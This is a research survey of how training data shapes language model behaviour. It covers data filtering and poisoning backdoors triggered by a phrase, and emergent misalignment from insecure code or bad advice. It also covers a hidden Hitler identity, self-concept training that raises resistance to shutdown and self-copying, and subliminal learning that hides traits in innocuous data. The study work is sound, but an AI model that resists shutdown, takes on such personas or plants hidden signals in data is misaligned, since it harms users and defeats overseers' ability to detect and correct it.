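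Filtering appears to work differently for toxicity and compliance with harmful requests than for precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered models. They hypothesise that precise facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can find, while a general disposition doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text. The results on AI misbehaviour fit this fairly well. Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices, but good examples lowered it much further, and adding filtering to good examples made little difference after post-training.

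### How few documents are enough

Models can learn some behaviours from very little text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted a small number of documents in the training data of each. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much other text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

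So for this behaviour the number of documents mattered, not their share of the data. A likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere else, so no other document pulls the model's predictions the other way. (Other training can still wear such a habit down. In a related test, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.)

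Text meant to change a chatbot's general disposition has to compete with far more other text, because the web is full of writing about how AI systems behave. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens of good examples, about 13,000 times as many as the 250 planted documents contained. They may not have needed that many, but nobody has shown how few would be enough. A narrow, odd habit, however, could come from a few hundred documents among billions, and a published summary that gives only the share of each kind of text would not reveal them.

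### Chatbots trained on old text

Some developers have gone further and replaced almost all the text, training only on documents from before a certain year. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a second model of the same design on modern web pages to allow controlled comparisons. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries.

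TypewriterLM's definitions of words reflect the period of its training text. Asked about "coach", its chat version described a covered vehicle drawn by two horses. It described a train as going 20 to 40 miles an hour behind a locomotive. It explained "matches" as matching things in competition and didn't mention the kind you strike. These are single answers, and differently worded questions might bring out other meanings.

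Luo and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a larger test. They had Claude rewrite about 2,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose and setting of an earlier age. On the rewritten questions, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The style of the pretraining text therefore affects how well a model answers a question, as well as how it words the answer.

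The models can also produce facts from after the period their training text was meant to cover. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War. TypewriterLM correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and Luo and colleagues traced this to a possible source, a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. Their filter had apparently used the series' starting date, 1882, instead of the volume's date. The match isn't perfect, since the model gave 27 November as the date and the volume gives 18 October.

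Such leaks look rare. When tested on historical events, TypewriterLM gave a correct year and further details for at most 0.1% of those after its cutoff. But it did so for only 6.2% of events before the cutoff, so it would probably fail to mention most of what had leaked. Modern social values could also have leaked, and they would be much harder to spot than a date.

Teaching these models to chat can also expose them to modern influences. Levine and colleagues began with prompts and replies made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias rather than ready-made chatbot conversations. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's replies in preference training, and finally fine-tuned talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After preference training with an AI judge, an earlier, smaller version of talkie was "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists familiar from websites.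 A judge's preferences can evidently give a model a modern habit even when the model writes the replies itself.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing a reply in their fine-tuning data to contain only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of common function words. But Claude wrote many of the questions and a modern model chose which examples to keep, so present-day taste still had some influence. Even with the word restriction, fine-tuning raised the share of pre-1913 events that TypewriterLM could recall in full from 0.9% to 6.2%, which suggests that chat training can bring out knowledge from pretraining without adding modern facts. Talkie's share rose from 2.9% to 34.5%, though Claude's part in its training may have contributed.

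Even so, a model trained on old text can't be assumed to stand in for the people of the time. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that the surviving historical record is biased and that each step of scanning and selection can increase the bias. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. Levine and colleagues also found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from raw machine transcriptions of old pages as from human transcriptions of the same pages. When talkie does worse than its modern twin, errors in the scanned text may be part of the reason.

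Talkie's developers also found an ability with no direct source in the training text. When the prompt included a few Python functions as examples, models trained on text from before 1931, decades before Python existed, sometimes wrote a correct new function. All of these programs were very simple. In one case, the model changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Someone who didn't know the cutoff might have concluded that the training data contained code.

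### Cost and model size

Retraining a model on changed text is the most direct way to show that a text caused a behaviour, but it shows this only for the retrained model. Tice and colleagues trained each version of their model once because each run took about 20,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or $35,000. Their margins of error cover differences between prompts, not between training runs. Three runs of each of the four main versions would have cost about $420,000. If each run cost as much as Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Think model, those twelve runs would cost $33 million, and the largest commercial chatbots are bigger than that model.

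It is hard to say whether the effects would be larger or smaller in commercial chatbots. The 250 planted documents worked equally well in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues found that the effects of pretraining were more persistent in larger models. But commercial developers do much more post-training, including the reinforcement learning that Tice and colleagues left out. This could weaken a disposition learned in pretraining, or strengthen one that happens to earn rewards.

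Researchers can use less compute by training a finished base model on the added text. Tice and colleagues needed only a billion extra tokens for this, less than 0.2% of the original training, so researchers could try it on much larger models whose parameters are public. But text added late may not have the same effect as text added earlier. After the same post-training, a model was less misaligned than the unfiltered one when bad examples had been spread throughout pretraining, but more misaligned when they had been added at the end.

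## Experiments that change the fine-tuning conversations

Fine-tuning takes far less computing than pretraining, so researchers can run many versions of an experiment and repeat each one. Most start with a finished chatbot, train it on a few hundred to a few thousand example conversations, and then ask it about topics the examples didn't cover.

A small set of examples can change answers to unrelated questions because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training adjusts those parameters to make the example replies more probable, and nothing in the procedure limits the change to the subject of the examples. If every example shows an assistant giving bad advice about car repairs, the model could learn false facts about cars, or it could become more likely to give bad advice in general. Either change would make the example replies more probable, but only the second would affect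 the model's answers about money or health.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

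The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports 20% on eight questions the team selected and 6% on 48 it had registered in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the model's general behaviour, because the team fixed those questions before seeing any results.

Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, mentioned earlier, kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone can't have been responsible. Both datasets differed from the original in what the replies implied about an assistant that would write them.

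Later work found some misalignment with the second control too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and found almost no misalignment on plain questions, but when they wrapped the same questions in wording that resembled the training requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the stated purpose did not reduce misalignment. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the educational control.

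The basic effect has held up much better, especially when models are trained on bad advice instead of code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. For *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight selected questions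 were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice from the same field.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A score carries much less information than thousands of written replies, so the model probably needed only a small change to produce the broader behaviour.

### Why bad advice spreads

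Wang and colleagues think the model takes on a bad character from its pretraining text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature that most strongly influenced misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activity of the ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the activity of the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

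Two later experiments found similar results in open models. When Vetter and colleagues amplified a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had never been trained on bad advice, 62% of its answers became misaligned. Amplifying random features had almost no effect. Nadaf found a small group of directions in the Qwen model's activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. Blocking random directions changed nothing, but blocking these reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. It also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the result is weaker evidence about why the advice spreads.

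Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve a character. They argue that the model simply generalises to prompts that it represents as similar to its training data. They measured how far each test prompt was from the centre of the training prompts in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported whichever layer of the model gave the strongest correlation, so predictions for single prompts would be worse. Rewriting the advice as code, or the code as advice, without changing its content cut misalignment by about half.

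Li and colleagues also told ordinary models to be evil, and found no consistent link between distance and harm. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning does not install an evil persona. The comparison does rule out a persona that is equally active everywhere, which is what we would expect a standing instruction to produce. But a persona that becomes active mostly in familiar contexts would also produce the correlation they found in fine-tuned models.

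Their stronger evidence is against the idea that all bad data brings out a single persona. They took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment should have fallen if it had the same cause in both models, but it rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues likewise found that different datasets led to different bad behaviour. Their code models tended to mention control and privacy violations, and their advice models tended to give harmful advice.

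Harmless data can also cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models became misaligned after training on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after training on popular tastes. They suggest that the model somehow perceives bad intent in the odd tastes. Perhaps the replies weaken the Assistant persona just by being unlike anything a helpful assistant normally writes, without pointing to a particular malicious persona.

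### Old bird names and a dictator's biography

Fine-tuning can also lead a model to adopt an identity that no example mentions. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on outdated names for birds, and the models then behaved as if they were living in the nineteenth century. This fits the idea that a model infers the source of its training text. Text with obsolete bird names was probably written long ago, and a writer from that time would also answer many other questions differently.

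For another dataset in the same work, the team wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography but were individually harmless. In one, the assistant names Wagner as its favourite composer. The answers identify Hitler only in combination. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer fits one famous person in three. If the answers are independent, only about one person in 59,000 fits the first ten (3¹⁰ = 59,049), and all 90 leave one plausible candidate.

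The team mixed these 90 examples with 3,000 ordinary ones and gave only the 90 a distinctive answer format. Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the same data. When asked to give its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of replies, and 11% of its answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally. So an ordinary test would probably have missed the identity, and checking the training examples one by one would have found nothing wrong.

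### Training only on statements about the self

Two studies from October 2026 fine-tuned models on conversations that didn't describe the behaviour being tested. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to. A model might learn that it is its file of parameters, its current running process, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. Each version had 1,200 short dialogues, which also explained what would count as the same self and when that self would end. Claude Opus 5 checked every dialogue to exclude preferences, intentions, actions, value judgments and claims about consciousness.

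The researchers then described a maintainer's plan to end one of these things while leaving the others alone, and asked whether the model approved. Other scenarios asked whether an identical copy was the same self and whether to make a copy that nobody needed. The results are averages over the five models:

| Trained to identify with | Change in refusing to end that thing | Called an identical copy itself | Approved an unneeded copy of itself |
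|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | – | under 1% | 15% |
| Its parameters | +45 points | 70% | 53% |
| Its running process | +52 points | 0% | 24% |
| Its model family | +27 points | 39% | 42% |
| Its goal | +8 points | 80% | 43% |
| Its preferences | +24 points | 83% | 45% |

The models didn't become more protective in general. In 14 of 20 cases, they refused less often to give up things they had not learned to identify with. Their self-conceptions also affected their choices in a scenario about building a successor. The untrained models chose a successor that would follow the human operator 96% of the time, but those that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose one that would be a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers.

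However, the dialogues do describe when the model "ends", and most characters in human writing try to avoid their own end. The model may have needed only that one word to connect the statements with resistance. That would support persona selection and make the result less mysterious than the filter makes it seem. Hao and Ho trained each version once, and every test was a choice between listed options, so nobody knows whether these models would try to copy themselves if they had the means.

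*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory of human psychology behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this model, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, memories, explanations and ways of coping. If something similar holds for language models, training them on the immediate thoughts alone should change the rest.

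The team had GPT-4o write reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who felt worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who believed the opposite of one of these. Automatic filters removed replies that named a belief or explained the speaker's thinking, which left about 343 replies for each of the six beliefs. Ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, were tested on 60 new situations covering parts of the theory that the training had left out, and chose one of six reactions to each. Before training, they chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time. When they chose a reaction with the same positive or negative tone as the trained belief, it matched that belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance, so the models had learned more than a general positive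 or negative tone.

Training on "incapable" reactions also made models less likely to answer factual questions. When the options included "I don't know", these models chose it 7 to 16 points more often than models trained on "capable" reactions. Without that option, both kinds of model answered about the same number of questions correctly. A developer who trained a chatbot to sound modest could therefore make it say "I don't know" to questions it could answer correctly, and a test without that option wouldn't show this.

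The layout of the data also affected the size of the shift. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, but 11 when the same sentences appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. The training prompt had described the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, and under other system prompts the effect was only 44% to 88% as large. Still, it appeared in every model and did not depend on replies that made the belief obvious.

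### Thousands of ordinary-looking datasets

Researchers had found only a few dozen such datasets before Ye and colleagues automated the search. They looked for data that met three criteria:

- **Elicitation.** Training on the data makes a chosen behaviour more common. Claude Opus 4.8 scores each reply 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour, and the average has to exceed the top of the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model.
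- **Naturalness.** The data reads like real post-training data. A language model compares datasets in pairs, and the results give each one a rating like a chess player's.
- **Surprise.** A reader wouldn't expect the side effect. Three versions of GPT-5.6 read the data and pick a behaviour from a list, and the score is the share that fail to pick the right one.

The team chose eight behaviours in advance. Four concern safety: giving instructions for self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user and resisting shutdown. The others are acting distressed, behaving as if it were the nineteenth century, preferring academic careers and favouring the Trisolarans, aliens from a science fiction novel.

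One search method imitates evolution. It starts with written descriptions of possible datasets, and a language model turns each into about 150 prompts and replies. The program trains Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on each dataset and keeps the descriptions that score best. A language model then makes small changes to these, and the cycle repeats. The score is

*b*^0.8 × *E*^0.2

where *b* combines naturalness and surprise, and *E* is the strength of the behaviour. Doubling *b* raises the score by 74% and doubling *E* raises it by only 15%, so the search strongly favours data that looks innocent over data with a large effect.

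A second method trains a language model to rewrite the replies in real fine-tuning data. The model's reward for each example depends on how much a training step on that example would favour answers that show the behaviour over neutral ones. In the other two methods, a model that has been told to hold the trait rewrites or filters existing data so that the data carries a hidden signal.

Together the methods produced 9,119 candidates. A stronger judge that the search had never used confirmed the side effect in 6,575 of them. All three auditors missed the behaviour in 20% of these confirmed cases, even when choosing from a list. In one such dataset, the examples were everyday questions with nothing distressing in them, but the trained model apologised repeatedly when criticised.

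The side effects also appear in models other than the small one used for the search. The team tried the datasets on five other models, and 72% had a measurable effect on all five. On the largest, which is eight times the size of the search model, 82% had one. The more surprising effects carried over less reliably. Of those that every auditor missed, 53% appeared in all five models, compared with 84% of those that the auditors identified.

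In the human test, 21 machine learning researchers who had passed an attention check made 168 predictions about a sample of 64 datasets. The scores mentioned earlier, 63% for the researchers and 86% for a language model (a version of GPT-5.6), count a prediction as correct if it named any of the eight behaviours that the data caused. Many datasets caused several, so random guessing would score 50%. However, 67% of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers without reading any data. The language model often gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. Counting only the intended behaviour gives a better comparison, and the language model still has a large advantage, with 57% against the researchers' 21% and 12.5% for random guessing.

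### How far the results apply to products

These results may not carry over to commercial chatbots, because developers mix their data. A set of 150 examples would make up 0.007% of the 2.15 million in OLMo 3's direct-answer round, and the other examples may cancel its effect. Model size is probably a smaller obstacle, because the original experiment used GPT-4o, a commercial model, and one of Hao and Ho's models had 120 billion parameters.

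Mixing bad training data with good data hides emergent misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the effect appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and found that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the system prompt included an instruction to answer as a Python string, the rate was 22% with only 20% insecure code. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers to a user who was bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were. A side effect in a product may therefore appear only in conversations that resemble the training data that caused it.

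Later training can reduce misalignment, though perhaps not completely. Wang and colleagues lowered the misalignment rate of their misaligned GPT-4o to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, Dubiński and colleagues still found 0.4% misaligned answers under the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without it. Even that low rate could produce many misaligned answers in a widely used chatbot.

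It is also unclear how often ordinary data has side effects. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that cause particular behaviours and found many, but their search doesn't show how common such datasets are. Many of the effects are modest, and some disappeared when the team trained again on the same data. A developer also wouldn't have the team's list of eight behaviours to check. Side effects do reach products at least occasionally. Anthropic found that a business-skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

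Whether a person or a model wrote the text may also matter. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. This limits what we can conclude from the experiments about human-written text. The result is less reassuring for products, because models write many of the replies that developers train on.

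Nearly all of these studies also use a language model to grade the answers. Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human scores on 200 answers and found a correlation of only about 0.6. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, so a small change in its scoring could move many answers across the misalignment threshold. Such errors matter less when comparing 35% with 0.42% than when comparing 5% with 8%.

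### Predicting and preventing side effects

Once a model has started to learn a behaviour, its spread to other subjects can be fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering advice in one subject and tested them on others. They found that

Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ)

where *p*ᵢₙ is the rate of the behaviour in the trained subject, *p*ₒᵤₜ is the rate in another subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. With invented values of α = −0.3 and β = 0.8, a rate of 50% in medical advice would predict 38% in advice on home repairs, and 84% would predict 69%. A line fitted to four models explained a median of 94% of the variation in the fifth for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. The method needs earlier measurements in both subjects, so it can't reveal a side effect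 that nobody has thought to test.

Common ways to restrain training, such as penalising large parameters, mostly moved models along the same line, so they reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned in the trained subject. Changing only the last three layers lowered β for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of subjects but made no difference for flattery.

Persona vectors might give an earlier warning. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits. To find one, they instructed the model in a system prompt to show the trait or its opposite, and compared its activity in the two cases. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) names evil, flattery and made-up facts as the first three traits, and reports that adding or subtracting the evil direction induces or suppresses misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*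 (2025) describes uses that include monitoring a model and screening training data. Developers can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, so that training doesn't have to shift the model as far in that direction to fit the data.

The toxic persona feature shows how such monitoring could work. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, it became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. But Li and colleagues' directions failed to transfer between code and medical advice, which suggests that a direction found with one dataset may miss, or even worsen, the effects of another.

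Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, trains on the same replies, and removes the instruction afterwards. Suppose a bad reply has a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 50% under one that asks for it. The training loss, −ln *p*, is then 0.7 with the instruction and 4.6 without it, so the data puts much less pressure on the model to change. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, exploits of grading flaws and odd tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

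Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, had similar success with code that cheats on tests, misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, flattery and abusive replies. Instructions that brought out the bad behaviour most strongly before training generally protected best against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But a small change in wording, from "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if", made one instruction much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that the instructions often fail to bring out emergent misalignment before training, possibly because the model still refuses harmful requests.

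A larger problem is that the instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the data built from Hitler's biography. Without a system prompt, seven of their ten models then gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of replies. Restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought back the Hitler identity.

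Training a model on replies it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning, seems to weaken the trigger. In one test, GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When prompted with the instruction used in training, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training replies and 11.6% if it had written them itself. Instructions that only resembled the original had no effect when the model had trained on its own replies.

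## Experiments with data that never mentions the trait it passes on

Most of the datasets described so far were connected to their side effects in some way, even if a reader might have missed it. Wrong medical advice, for instance, suggests a careless adviser. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), the data has no apparent connection to the trait. A teacher model with some trait writes text about something else, and a student model picks up the trait by training on that text.

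### Passing on a preference through numbers

The best-known version uses lists of numbers:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of random numbers. After 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for example, it might write 654, 823 and 571.
3. A program throws out every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
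4. The researchers fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists, without the teacher's system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Cloud and colleagues found it for only a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later got strong effects from the same model. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, one version of the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. Asking directly can also miss the preference, since many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word but brought up their teacher's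 animal in answers to everyday questions.

Ye and colleagues count 22 datasets in the original work. Some consist of code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and the traits include favourite trees and misalignment. The misalignment result matters most for safety because, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, a misaligned teacher could pass on misalignment through a dataset that contains no misaligned replies.

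Skills can pass between models too. In an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues that Feng and colleagues repeated, the teacher had learned to count letters in strings of words. It got 93% of new questions right, compared with 10% for the untrained model. Students trained only on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions became better at counting letters than students trained on the untrained model's answers.

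Control experiments rule out some simple explanations. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained control students on number lists from a model without the animal preference. These students did not acquire it, so training on numbers alone does not produce the preference. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies, which kept every number but destroyed the order. This sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that the signal was mostly in the sequences rather than in a few frequently used numbers.

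Number frequencies alone reproduce more of the effect in some models than in others. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in a set of lists with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher began a reply with each number. These artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, a family of small open models, and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A simple count of the numbers might therefore show that one teacher's lists are unusual but miss most of the signal in another's.

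### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why the student should move towards the teacher. Suppose both start with the same parameters, θ₀, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount *D*. Its outputs then change by about *JD*, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes by one unit. The student trains to reduce the squared difference between its own outputs, *z*(θ), and the teacher's:

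loss = ½ ‖*z*(θ) − *z*(θ₀ + *D*)‖²

At the start, the difference is −*JD*. A small training step of size η, taken in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, is

step = η *J*ᵀ*JD*

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its inner product with *D*:

*D* · step = η *D*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*JD* = η ‖*JD*‖² ≥ 0

The result is a squared length, so it can't be negative, and the student never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the training examples are about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, *D* is the direction that made the trait stronger, and the student's step will also strengthen the trait or leave it unchanged. If the student starts from different parameters, its own table of sensitivities replaces the first *J*, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative.

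An example with invented numbers shows how limited the guarantee is. Take two parameters and one output, with *J* = (1, 2), *D* = (3, −1) and η = 0.1. Then *JD* = 3 − 2 = 1 and the student's step is (0.1, 0.2). The inner product with *D* is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive, as guaranteed. But the teacher's second parameter went down while the student's went up, so a behaviour that depended only on that parameter would have moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

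In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and clothing, then trained copies of them, the teachers, to confuse trousers with sandals. The students started as the original networks and were trained only on the teachers' outputs for digits. Students with one simple design made the trouser mistake about 41% as often as their teachers, but those with a convolutional design, which is common in image recognition, almost never made it. In the convolutional networks, the teachers' outputs for digits evidently contained little or no information about the change that caused the mistake.

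The argument also covers only one small step, whereas training on even the smallest dataset in Feng and colleagues' experiments took about 450. The first step changes the student's parameters and therefore *J*, so later steps are not guaranteed to move the student towards the teacher. Zhang and Chen found that as teachers moved further from the shared start, students at first learned more, then less.

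A more basic gap is that the argument doesn't directly apply to the chatbot in the cat experiment. The teacher's preference there comes from a system prompt, which doesn't change any parameters, so *D* is zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation that covers this case, in which the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in some direction and the student learns to produce a similar shift without the prompt. That would also make a shared starting model useful, since a different model may not represent the shift in the same way.

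### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small added set. For each table of parameters *W*₀, the model instead uses

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin tables, α sets the size of the change and *r*, the rank, sets how many independent directions it can have. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

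In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of this method. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and high ones, and absent under full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, from the same month, also found no effect under full fine-tuning in three models.

Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion was too strong. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. Full fine-tuning on 25,800 lists still had almost no effect (the student named the cat only 3% of the time), but 500,000 lists produced a strong preference. Repeating a small set of lists many times was much less effective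 than adding new ones. Tang and colleagues also found the effect under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary.

Restricting how a model can change during training makes the effect much easier to produce. Feng and colleagues think this is because a preference for an animal is a simple change to a model, and the restriction favours simple solutions. Penalising large changes had a similar result, which supports this explanation. These restrictions strengthened a side effect that a developer might expect them to prevent.

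These results probably overstate what would happen by accident. For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference. A developer would more likely choose the rate that produces the model best at predicting new examples from the same source. When the researchers chose that way, the preferences for cats and dolphins still passed to students at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs hardly did at any rank.

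Nief and colleagues' finding that a trait's appearance can depend on the system prompt still stands. They trained a student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. With the same prompt at test time, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers. With no system prompt, it did so in 12.9% at the same rank, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. A test under one system prompt could therefore miss a trait that users would encounter under another. Feng and colleagues' results don't bear on this, because they tested their students with the same default prompt they had used in training.

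### Hidden signals in ordinary data

Lists of random numbers are rare in real training data, so two other methods are closer to what developers do. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an existing collection of preference pairs and write nothing new. Their method, logit-linear selection, scores each pair by how much a system prompt *s* would strengthen a model's preference for the better reply:

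score = ln [*p*(better | *s*) / *p*(worse | *s*)] − ln [*p*(better) / *p*(worse)]

Suppose the model normally assigns the better reply twice the probability of the worse one, and 2.2 times the probability when a system prompt tells it that it loves owls. The score is then ln(2.2/2), or about 0.1. The pair need not have anything to do with owls. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them without the system prompt.

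Syla and Li (2026) explain, in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, that the method relies on many weak signals adding up. Each example can be pictured as an arrow of length 1 that points almost at random but leans towards the trait by 0.02, which is too little to notice when reading the examples one at a time. Over 10,000 examples, the leanings add up to 200, while the random parts mostly cancel and total only about 100 (the square root of 10,000).

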